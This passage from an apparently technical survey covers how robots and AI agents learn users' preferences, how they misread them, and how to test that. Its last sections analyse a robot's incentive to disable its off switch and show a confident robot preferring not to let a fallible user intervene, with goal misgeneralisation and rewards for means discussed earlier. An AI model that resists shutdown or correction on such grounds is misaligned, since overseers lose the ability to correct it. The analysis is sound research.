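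These networks were small and started with no information about mouths or spoons. A language model would be much less likely to reward a robot for feeding the back of someone's head. Its general knowledge would help less in working out that a user liked large boxes if all the large boxes they owned happened to be red.

### Choosing better comparisons, and giving reasons

The arithmetic above is a reason to look for comparisons that separate the features. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried this in six small grid worlds. In some, the robot carries a glass of water that ripples when the robot moves and settles when it stops. Robots in the recordings usually walk to the goal and stop there, so still water is correlated with success, and a network may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

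Their method picks the recording whose place in the user's ranking would reveal most about the reward function. It then finds that place with a few comparisons, and the finished ranking shows how the recording compares with all the others. With the same number of comparisons, the method had a higher average score than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks. In the grid world with lava, it scored 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. The statistical support is modest because each method had only five runs per task, and every method did badly on the hardest task. The difference in scores came from how many of the five runs ended with the network rewarding the wrong feature.

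Hwang and colleagues get the missing information from the user, who gives a reason with each comparison, such as "because the cube is larger". Their system, ReCouPLe, represents each movement as a list of numbers, or a point in a many-dimensional space. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the same space, and the system splits each movement into a part that lies along that direction and a remainder. During training, the part along the reason has to account for the user's choice, while the remainder has to score about the same for both movements. A looser version requires only that the two movements' scores differ more for the part along the reason than for the remainder.

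They tested it on simulated tasks with a large and a small cube, one red and one blue. The robot always had to handle the larger one. In training, the larger cube was red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the pushing and placing tasks. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each network, working from camera images, still preferred the right movement.

| Task, colours swapped | Trained on two tasks, no reasons | Trained on two tasks, reasons | Trained on four tasks, no reasons | Trained on four tasks, reasons |
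|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 16.7% | 70.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 67.3% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | not used | not used | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | not used | not used | 58.7% | 98.0% |

A score of 16.7% is far below chance, so that network was mostly choosing by colour. Reasons helped on every task. Adding more tasks also helped, even without reasons, presumably because a network that sees large red cubes in one task and large blue ones in another has some of the contrast it needs. When the networks received measurements instead of images, reasons helped less, and on one of the four tasks they made the result worse (86.0%, compared with 90.7% without them).

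Users would not have to explain every choice. With measurements as input, accuracy on the picking task after the swap was 82.0% when every comparison came with a reason and 78.3% when only a quarter did. A network trained on that task alone, without reasons, reached 54.0%. Wording the reasons in 16 different ways improved accuracy slightly. The robots that learned to act from these rewards also did better after the swap.

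However, a program supplied all the reasons, and on the cube tasks those reasons were always true and identified the only thing that mattered. People are less reliable about their own reasons. The participant who described the email addresses they would accept, for example, then accepted a different kind. If a user says "because it's larger" but also likes that the robot moved slowly, the strict version of ReCouPLe will train the network to ignore the speed.

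### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

A robot that is wrong about why the user acted can misjudge what they want, even if it observes the right features accurately. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

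Each repeat purchase makes the robot more confident that the user prefers that product, but a shopper who sees only one pack will buy it whatever their preference. As with the user who washes all the fruit on the day of purchase, the behaviour isn't evidence for either hypothesis. Similarly, a user may keep the pans on the floor at home because the cupboard door is stuck, not because they want them there.

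In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, mistakes about which options the person had usually made no difference to what the robot did, but a few led to very bad results. The largest losses came when the person lacked the best option and also had options the robot did not know about. In the most extreme case, the person chose what was, by their true preferences, the worst of the options the robot thought they had. The robot took this choice as their favourite, and so moved towards the opposite of what they wanted.

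People also make mistakes when choosing among options they do have. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A robot that attributes the late nights to a preference for short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

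Could a robot learn the person's goals and their mistakes together, by looking for the simplest account of everything they do? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it could not. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function *R*, and a planner *p* that turns the reward function into behaviour, errors included. The robot sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a strange enough planner can turn any goal into any behaviour. Take a user who nearly always puts mugs in the cupboard but now and then leaves one in the fridge. The sensible reading is that they want mugs in the cupboard and are sometimes absent-minded. These readings predict the same behaviour:

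- The user wants nothing at all, and simply carries out these actions.
- The user wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake. The mug in the fridge is deliberate.
- The user wants to avoid everything they do, and fails every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The three strange readings need little more than a description of the behaviour, so their programs are among the shortest. The program for the sensible reading must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large each one is, which they argue makes it longer. A mirror image of the sensible reading gives the user the opposite goals and a planner that works against them. This adds only two minus signs, so its program is about as long as the sensible one.

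The robot could resolve the ambiguity over washing and slicing by seeing the user in enough situations. It may still be unable to tell whether an action reflects what the user wants or is a mistake, because both readings can match the user's behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs some assumptions about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, that it cannot get from watching behaviour.

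One reply is that the argument proves too much. The same reasoning would show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics, since "the universe began empty, and then everything we have observed happened" also fits the data. On this view, the sensible reading may be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. The objection is fair against the claim about the three strange readings, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments and call a conjecture. It is weaker against the mirror image, in which the user wants the opposite of everything they seem to want. If the two minus signs add three bits to the description, a simplicity prior gives the reversed goals one-eighth of the weight of the real ones. That is a lot for such a theory, and no later observation will reduce it.

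The comparison with physics also fails in practice. If two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use, according to *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the two researchers. But it does matter which preferences a robot attributes to a person, because a robot that serves the reversed goals will behave very differently from one that serves the real ones.

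Shah and colleagues accept the impossibility result and get around it by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person's choices are close to the best ones, or that the person's goals in some of the tasks are already known. A neural network then learns how the person plans, mistakes included. In simulated navigation tasks, this produced better reward functions than assuming the wrong kind of mistake. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the person's mistakes.

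### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No robot will ever have a perfect model of its user, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to large errors in the reward the robot infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that, in the worst case, a tiny difference between the real person and the model can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. But they had to construct this case by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot saw. They also proved that, under a further condition, the expected error in the reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model, so improving the model lowers this limit. The condition is, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. In their tests, which included recordings of real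 people playing a moon-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measured the distance between reward functions. Suppose one function gives a washed apple 0.01 and an unwashed one 0, and another reverses these values. The numbers are nearly equal, but an agent maximizing the first would wash the apple and an agent maximizing the second would leave it unwashed. Skalse and Abate add that Hong and colleagues leave open how often their condition holds. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

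The objection about distance seems right, and it weakens the reassuring theorem. But the experiments still suggest that ordinary human quirks are usually less harmful than the ones a mathematician can construct. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulated tasks that assuming noisy rationality did great harm when the person was short-sighted or biased in some other way, but that a robot that assumed the right type of bias and the wrong amount often did much better. An engineer may therefore gain a good deal from a rough idea of how people go wrong, for example that they put things down wherever is nearest when they are tired.

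A robot with the wrong model of its user tends to copy the user's mistakes and workarounds. If the user keeps pans on the floor because the cupboard is broken, the robot goes on putting them there after someone repairs the cupboard. Seeing more of the same behavior makes the robot more confident in its wrong model. The user can often correct the mistake by explaining the reason for their behavior.

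### When a typical user stands in for this one

Agents built on language models get the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for largely from text about how people live. Such an agent will give little weight to the possibility that a user hates everything they do, and it can guess that a mug in the fridge was put there by mistake. But the same knowledge can lead it to dismiss a real preference as a mistake.

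Even an agent that reasoned perfectly would misjudge some users. Suppose one household in a thousand keeps its fruit on the bed, and the robot is five times as likely to see someone put fruit there in such a household as in one where people are just putting the shopping down. The odds that a household keeps its fruit on the bed start at 1:999, and each demonstration multiplies them by five. After three demonstrations they are 125:999, a probability of 11%, so the robot puts the fruit in the kitchen. It takes five demonstrations for the bed to become more likely than not. This policy is sensible across all thousand households, but its errors fall on the people with unusual habits.

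Language models also fail to use evidence that they have. For example, one agent put a user's toys on a table although its memory recorded that they belonged on a bench. More demonstrations would fix a lack of evidence, but they might not fix this problem. Making the model state the user's preference before it plans has helped.

A robot that ignores its user errs by assuming common preferences, and it makes the same errors for different users. This is easy to miss, because the robot will look well informed whenever the user's preferences are common. GPT-5.5, for example, named most placement preferences correctly without seeing any demonstrations.

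### Goal misgeneralisation

Some of these failures are examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Chen and colleagues mention a well-known case from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must collect a coin. In training, the coin was always on the right, so agents could learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin.

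Tien and colleagues use "goal misgeneralisation" narrowly, for cases where the training reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong goal. In their own experiments the learned reward function was itself wrong, which they call reward misidentification. A user who watches the spoon go past their mouth can't tell which of these went wrong, but an engineer needs to know whether to repair the reward function or the training that follows it.

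Learning a coincidental feature is therefore the clearest example of goal misgeneralisation. It fits the narrow definition when the training signal was right, as in CoinRun, but only a looser definition when the robot learned its reward function from comparisons. Ambiguous evidence can also lead to goal misgeneralisation. For example, the robot that believed its user cared most about having the apple whole had served the right apple every day until the water was cut off.

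A wrong model of the user differs from goal misgeneralisation because the robot is already mistaken about the user in the situations it learned from. If it went back to the same shop, it would buy the flashy peanuts when the user would have been happier with the other pack. Relying on a typical user is usually different from goal misgeneralisation too, since the robot's belief never matched this user. But if developers trained an agent only in conventional households, "do what people usually want" and "do what this user wants" would produce the same behaviour throughout training. If the agent learned the first goal, that would be goal misgeneralisation, and it would show when the agent served its first unusual user.

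### Finding the cause

One mistake can have several causes. A robot whose evidence is ambiguous will fall back on what it assumes about a typical user. An outdated memory can produce the same mistake as any of the other causes, so it makes sense to first check when the robot learned the preference. Each test below is based on the mechanisms described above and changes one factor while keeping the rest the same.

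| Symptom | Likely cause | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does well until its usual option is unavailable, then picks the wrong substitute | The evidence fits several preferences | Offer the user a choice between the substitutes. If either answer would have been consistent with everything the robot had seen, the evidence was ambiguous |
| The robot predicts the user's choices well but behaves oddly when it acts, or fails when an irrelevant detail changes | It learned a feature that accompanied the right one | Change only the suspected feature, for example by swapping the colours of two boxes, and see whether the robot's choice follows it |
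| The robot repeats the user's slips or workarounds, and grows surer as it sees more of them | It has the wrong model of the person | Remove the obstacle or point out the option the user missed, and see whether the user still does the same thing |
| The robot does the conventional thing for an unusual user | A typical user has replaced this one | Give the robot another user's history. If its behaviour stays the same, it is not using the history. If it changes, add more evidence about the first user and see whether the error goes away |

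## Testing whether an agent has learned its user's preferences

The tests in the table above start from a mistake that someone has already noticed. The procedure below is for an engineer who has to decide whether a household robot is ready and needs to find such mistakes before its users do. Each step exposes an error that the others can miss.

### Score the task and the preference separately

Each test task needs two lists of checks: one for what anyone making the request would expect, such as an apple on the table, and one for the choices on which users differ, such as whether the apple is whole. A robot that passes the first list but fails the second has misread its user's preferences.

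*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to score agents that operate a phone. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models tested, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but made only 69.4% of the user-dependent choices correctly. It got everything right in 47.7% of tasks.

Evaluators should decide beforehand how to score a preference when the task fails. In LIBERO-PeRM, Li and colleagues score satisfaction as zero when the task fails, so a clumsy robot can look as though it ignores its user's preferences. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by also reporting satisfaction for completed tasks alone.

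People should also review a sample of the automatic scores. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop, all dealing with the same customer-service agent. A program then scored each conversation by comparing the final booking or order with the expected one. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes. Ning and colleagues' automatic judge, a language model, did better. Its results matched those of human reviewers on 95.7% of individual checks, though the reviewers were applying a checklist and not judging as users.

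### Run the test without evidence, then with the answer

Run the same tasks three times. In one run, withhold everything about the user, which shows what the agent's prior achieves. In another, supply the usual demonstrations, answers or memories. In the last, state the true preference outright, as Xu and colleagues did. The share of the possible improvement that the agent obtained from its evidence is then:

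(score with evidence − score without) / (score with true preference − score without)

In ADAPT, the three scores were 42.9%, 28.6% and 65.5%, so the agent trained to ask questions obtained about 39% of the possible improvement. (The figure is rough because the agents also differed in their training.)

An agent that scores low even when given the true preference has a planning or execution problem. If it scores high without any evidence of the preference, the test is flawed because the preferences are easy to guess, as many of the placement preferences in Preference-based Planning were. On iPrefBench, Qwen3.8-27B got about 35% of the choices that depended on the user's history right without seeing that history. Giving it the 50 most relevant past events raised this to 63%, and giving it the full record brought no further improvement.

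### Change the room, the objects and the preference

It helps to change the room, the objects and the user's preference one at a time, since each change exposes a different error. If performance drops in a new room, the agent has learned something about the old room along with the preference. If performance drops with new objects, the agent's rule is too narrow or rests on a coincidental feature such as colour. If the preference changes and the agent's behaviour doesn't, the agent is relying on its prior or on an outdated memory.

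Robotics companies have begun to publish results from unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoid robots made by Figure, a Californian company, completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them. The tasks included making beds and folding towels. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Working in new homes is a demanding test, but success meant finishing the whole task, so a towel folded in thirds would presumably have counted even if the household folds its towels in half.

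A test of whether an agent responds to a change of preference should keep the room and objects the same and give the agent evidence from two users who want opposite things. It should also include a run without evidence for each user, because one set of preferences may be easier to guess, as in the test by Liang and colleagues.

iPrefBench includes three subtler changes:

- The user asks for something that contradicts their habits, such as a premium ride when they usually take the cheapest.
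- The user's recent choices differ from older ones, for example several months of aisle seats after many flights by the window.
- The option the user normally prefers is unavailable.

In the first two cases, the agents got fewer user-dependent choices right than they did on average, but the number of operations they completed did not fall comparably. In the third, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual. They seem to ask for help when something blocks them, but not when the evidence about the user conflicts. Each case covers only 10 to 13 tasks, so this pattern needs to be tested on more tasks.

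### Count unnecessary questions as well as missed ones

An agent can get the right result by asking about everything or by making a lucky guess, so the tester also has to score its questions, which requires knowing which ones were necessary. Ning and colleagues designed iPrefBench to separate necessary questions from unnecessary ones. Its 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, owned by an invented user with 3,051 recorded past events. Every detail missing from an instruction either can be recovered from this history or is known only to the user, in which case the agent has to ask.

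Suppose the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The history shows which restaurant they mean, but not the time or the number of guests. The researchers score the agent's questions with two measures:

- **Recall** is the share of the details known only to the user that the agent asked about. Low recall exposes unsupported guessing.
- **Precision** is the share of the agent's requests for information that obtained a new detail of this kind. Low precision exposes a failure to use the history, or a tendency to ask about things that don't matter.

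An agent that asks which restaurant and what time, but not how many guests, scores 50% on both. The table shows some of the results as percentages, including those for two models that the researchers also tested with a separate step for asking questions before acting.

| Model | Whole task right | Choices recoverable from history | Choices known only to the user | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
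| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | 53.8 | 73.9 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking first | 35.4 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 60.9 |

Kimi K3 was correct on 39.3% of the details known only to the user but asked about only 15.9% of them, so many of its correct choices were probably lucky guesses. The separate asking step helped both models a great deal, though it also led them to ask more unnecessary questions. Qwen3.8-27B asked about 33.6% of the details it could learn only from the user when it had no history, but only 21.2% when it had the full history. A robot that remembers a lot about its user may likewise guess too readily.

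The researchers also read through failed attempts and found two ways the agent failed to ask when it should have. Sometimes it noticed that a detail was missing, considered asking, and guessed anyway. At other times it never noticed it had a choice to make. For example, an agent booking a round trip left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged. A stricter rule about when to ask could help only in the first case.

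Most of this method also works for robots. The tester can label each unstated detail of a household task in the same way and, as the researchers did, make the right answer differ from the default where possible. For example, if the robot normally takes the white plate, the user should want the blue one. The tester also needs a third label for details that the robot can discover by looking, such as a table already laid for two.

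The scores themselves don't apply to robots. The phone agents received the user's history as an accurate written log, while a robot would have to extract it from what its cameras recorded. Failing to ask a question can also do more harm in a kitchen, because the user can often cancel a booking but can't undo the slicing of an apple. iPrefBench also has only one user, so it can't show whether an agent serves some people worse than others.

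### Report the worst-served users beside the average

An agent's average success rate can look acceptable even when the agent does much worse with one group of people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries use a retail customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with American participants overall, 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The rate was lowest, at 33.4%, for AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, though that group had only 22 people.

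The average is also less certain than it looks. In Hyk and Saisubramanian's study with 30 people, CLIPR averaged 84.0% on decisions similar to its examples, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points between participants. The uncertainty in the average is:

- standard error = 19.7 / √30 ≈ 3.6 points
- 95% interval ≈ ±1.96 × 3.6 ≈ ±7 points

The true average could therefore plausibly be from 77% to 91%. Halving this range would take four times as many people, or 120. A comparison between two methods can be more precise than this if the same people use both, because differences between people largely cancel out.

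The interval describes the average and gives little information about any one person. If 27 people scored 90% and three scored 30%, the average would also be 84%, with a standard deviation of about 18 points.

However, the lowest score in a study is partly bad luck. Each participant made only 14 decisions of this kind. If CLIPR had the same 84% chance of being right for everyone, it would still typically get only nine of the 14 right (64%) for the unluckiest of 30 people. The tester should give the users with the lowest scores a fresh set of tasks before concluding that the agent serves them badly.

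### Check the simulated users against people

Simulated users can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Comparing them with people exposes results that depend on an unusually helpful user.

**Simulated users answer too readily.** In Zhou and colleagues' study, a real customer might ask for help with "a return under Sarah", while a simulated one would supply a full name, email address, order number and date in one message. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote, but 1% of what GPT-4o wrote in the same role. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users in the setting closest to housework, with 45 people cooking in a simulated kitchen while an assistant watched and gave advice. The simulated users wrote messages about as long as people's, but spoke to the assistant much more often. A robot tested with such users will seem to learn more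 from each question, and need fewer questions, than it would in a real home.

**Simulated users complain less than people.** When GPT-4o played a customer, it used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. It was also more likely to suggest another approach, while people used more accusatory language, such as "This is ridiculous". This is a problem for tests of agents that learn from corrections, because those tests often assume that the user objects to every mistake. Telling each simulated user how much to trust the assistant may partly fix this. When Zheng and colleagues did so, the simulated users disagreed with the assistant's advice about as often as people did.

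**Simulated users don't contradict themselves in the way people do.** *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots, then both rate and rank them. People ranked their highest-rated chatbot first only 68.8% of the time, even though they did both in one sitting. GPT-4o, given a person's profile and shown their conversations, picked the same favourite as the person 40.1% of the time. When it held the conversations itself, it did so 32.3% of the time. Guessing would match 25% of the time, so these scores are about a third and a sixth of the way from chance to a person's own consistency. GPT-4o was inconsistent in a different way, favouring whichever chatbot came first in its prompt.

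Even so, the simulated users' overall ranking of the four chatbots was almost exactly the same as people's. Simulated users can therefore be good enough to compare methods on average but still be poor evidence that an agent understands a particular person.

These differences affect the results. Zhou and colleagues' agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues found that replacing one simulated user with another could change an agent's success rate by nearly nine points. Simulated users made the agent look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They also changed the apparent cause of failure. The researchers blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures with simulated users but only 24.5% with people, whose own misunderstandings caused most of the rest. An engineer working only from simulations would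 put too much effort into improving the agent's execution and too little into helping it cope with users who are unclear.

Neither a stronger model nor a better prompt reliably makes simulated users behave like people. Zhou and colleagues scored 31 simulated users out of 100 on how closely they resembled people. The best scored 76.0, while people themselves scored 92.7. Telling one simulated user to behave more like the people in the study improved some habits but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

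The profiles behind simulated users can also be too tidy. Benchmark designers need a right answer for each case, so they remove doubtful ones. When the evidence in iPrefBench's invented history was weak or mixed, the researchers edited the history until it supported a clear preference. Hyk and Saisubramanian told their simulated user never to invent preferences outside its profile, whereas a real person may form a preference only when the robot asks. A profile written by a language model may also be easier for another language model to guess, since both learned from similar text. Hyk and Saisubramanian acknowledge that their main tests measure whether a method recovers a known profile, not whether the profile resembles a real person's preferences.

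Some common checks don't test whether a simulated user is realistic. Ning and colleagues found that 96.6% of their simulated user's answers were faithful to its profile and gave only what the agent had asked for. This shows that the model plays the character well, but not that real users behave like the character. *PACT* (2026), a project on household robots that ask questions, had real participants match simulated people's behaviour to descriptions of their traits. They did so more often than chance, but a caricature would pass that test easily. The project's protocol also includes a more useful check, which compares the simulated people's intentions with those of real people over several days.

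Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. For preference learning, those people should act on their own preferences and make some choices twice. Their consistency shows how high a score the agent could reasonably reach.

### Continue the test in real homes

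A single session can't reveal problems that develop over time, such as memories becoming outdated or users no longer bothering to correct the robot. However, no published trial appears to have measured how well a robot built on a language model learned its users' unstated preferences over several sessions in their own homes. The closest trials each lack at least one of these features.

- **Sunday's home robot, Memo**, spent several weeks in 20 homes. As 周 reports, it did 121 folding jobs, or about six per home, for families from the company's waiting list. The published results concern how much it folded and how rarely it needed help.
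- **Two family robots** stayed for several days but followed plans made in advance. *ELLA* (2026) describes a storytelling robot that spent eight days in each of ten homes, teaching words that parents had chosen. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a robot gave reminders in eight homes for about four days, following a schedule that researchers had written for each family.
- **Assistive robots** have gone into homes with the user making the choices. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, a feeding robot whose users state their preferences for GPT-4o to turn into changes in its behaviour. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports a long-term trial of a robot that the user steers with muscle signals, and notes that few robots of this kind have had repeated use in homes.
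- **Two studies of learning over time** took place elsewhere. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), carers teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a university's test house. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) had ten people use a smart-home assistant running on a laboratory computer. Their ratings of how well it retained their preferences rose as the conversations went on.

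A rise in users' ratings is weak evidence that an agent has learned their preferences, because people also change as they get used to a system. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked language models for advice over five days, and found that several changes came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. A home trial therefore needs a comparison group whose robot doesn't learn, or periods when the robot works without its memory. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether users are more satisfied because the robot has learned about them or because they have adapted to it.

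### How the main benchmarks compare

No benchmark in the table combines real people's preferences with a deliberate change in them, so an engineer has to test the two separately.

| Benchmark | Source of preferences | Users | What the agent receives | Do preferences change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based Planning | List of 290 written by researchers | Simulated by a program | Three demonstrations, as video or text | No |
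| PARSEC | 72 people's own arrangements | Real | Five past arrangements and part of a sixth | No |
| DegustaBot | 199 people's own table settings | Real | Up to four past tables | No |
| ADAPT | Written profiles of 16 users | Simulated by a language model | Text and answers to questions | No |
| MEMENTO | Facts and routines written for the test | Scripted | Instructions and records of earlier tasks | No |
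| PAHF, by Liang and colleagues | Invented profiles of 40 users in the household test | Simulated by a language model | Text, answers and corrections | Yes, reversed halfway |
| LIBERO-PeRM, by Li and colleagues | List of 37 written by researchers | None; the instruction states the preference | Camera images and text | No |
| iPrefBench, by Ning and colleagues | One invented user | Simulated by a language model | Phone screens, a written history and answers | Yes, in 10 of 130 tasks |

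## What a misread preference means for whether the agent does as its user intends

A test can measure how often a robot misreads its user's preferences. How much each misreading matters depends on how far the robot goes in acting on it and whether the user can stop the robot in time.

### Why greater skill does not help

If a robot has wrongly inferred that its user wants the apple sliced, greater skill only helps it slice the apple faster and more neatly. Greater skill can even make the result worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for robots whose objective leaves out something the user values.

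In their model, the user wants more of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Their main example is a website that recommends content, but the model also applies to a home robot. Suppose a user values clean dishes, clean floors, quiet and care with fragile things. Each gets a score of zero or more, the user's benefit is the sum of the scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The robot's objective includes only dishes and floors.

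| Stage | Dishes | Floors | Quiet | Care | Robot's score | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Robot's optimum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the robot makes the user better off. Past the midpoint, its score keeps rising while the user's benefit falls, and the user ends up worse off than with no robot. A less capable robot that got stuck midway would have left the user better off.

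Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is stronger than this example. Whatever level of harm we name, the robot will eventually push the user's benefit below it, provided that:

- The objective omits at least one attribute and stays fixed while the robot pursues it as far as possible.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or worse than any level we care to name. This tends to happen when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or costs more.
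- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The last condition matters most in a home. In the table, quiet and care can't fall below zero, which limits the loss. There is also a limit to how noisy a real kitchen can get, but a child's safety there can fall much further.

One remedy is for the robot to avoid changing anything its objective doesn't mention, so that any gain in its score is a real gain for the user. But in the example above, the robot then couldn't do anything, because cleaner dishes or floors would necessarily mean less quiet or care. Another remedy is for the user to keep revising the objective, here by telling the robot to stop at the midpoint. This works if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the user to react, and doesn't interfere with the revision.

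An objective can also wrongly reward a step that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a small reward for such a step. Finishing the task earns much more, but the agent must then wait a long time before it can earn anything again, so it scores better by staying at the intermediate step. Similarly, a tidying robot with a small reward for holding cups might keep holding a cup instead of putting it away.

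### The assistance game

An assistance game makes revision part of the robot's task. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined one as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and *θ* stands for what the human values. Only the human knows *θ*, so the robot starts with a prior over it and updates that prior as it watches the human act. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. For example, a robot that sees its user head for the coffee machine every morning should bring the user coffee. If it adopted the user's goal as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

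Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot saw two staples, it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

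The best pair of strategies depends on the person and the robot having coordinated in advance, which the paper acknowledges is not feasible with real people. Milli and Dragan's result on robots that misinterpret a person's behavior as teaching shows what can go wrong without that coordination.

### Why an uncertain robot accepts correction

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't finish the job while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how uncertainty about the user's preferences can remove that reason. The robot in the paper can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the user to allow the plan or switch the robot off. If the user always decides correctly, the robot can infer from being switched off that its plan was bad and that it is better off not having carried it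 out.

Let *U* be the value of the plan to the user, with zero for doing nothing. The benefit of waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is:

Δ = the smaller of P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0] and P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0]

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

The robot that found a sheet of scribbles on the desk faced this choice. Throwing the sheet away was worth 10 points if the user wanted it gone and −20 if not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise represents the robot's belief as a single probability that the action is good. The table shows how the benefit of waiting changes with that probability, ignoring any penalty for interrupting the user. The last column assumes the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten.

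| Robot's confidence | Value of acting at once | Benefit of waiting, reliable user | Benefit of waiting, fallible user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0.2 | −0.81 |

If the user is reliable, the benefit of letting them intervene shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more certain, but never becomes negative. A robot that is at least 95% sure expects to do better by not letting the user intervene if the user is fallible. This can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

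But the robot may be overconfident. Suppose it is 99% sure that each of many such plans is good, but only 80% of them are. It expects to lose 0.81 points by waiting for the fallible user, when waiting would actually gain 2.8. It therefore ignores the user when it most needs correcting. Making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants would also make it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

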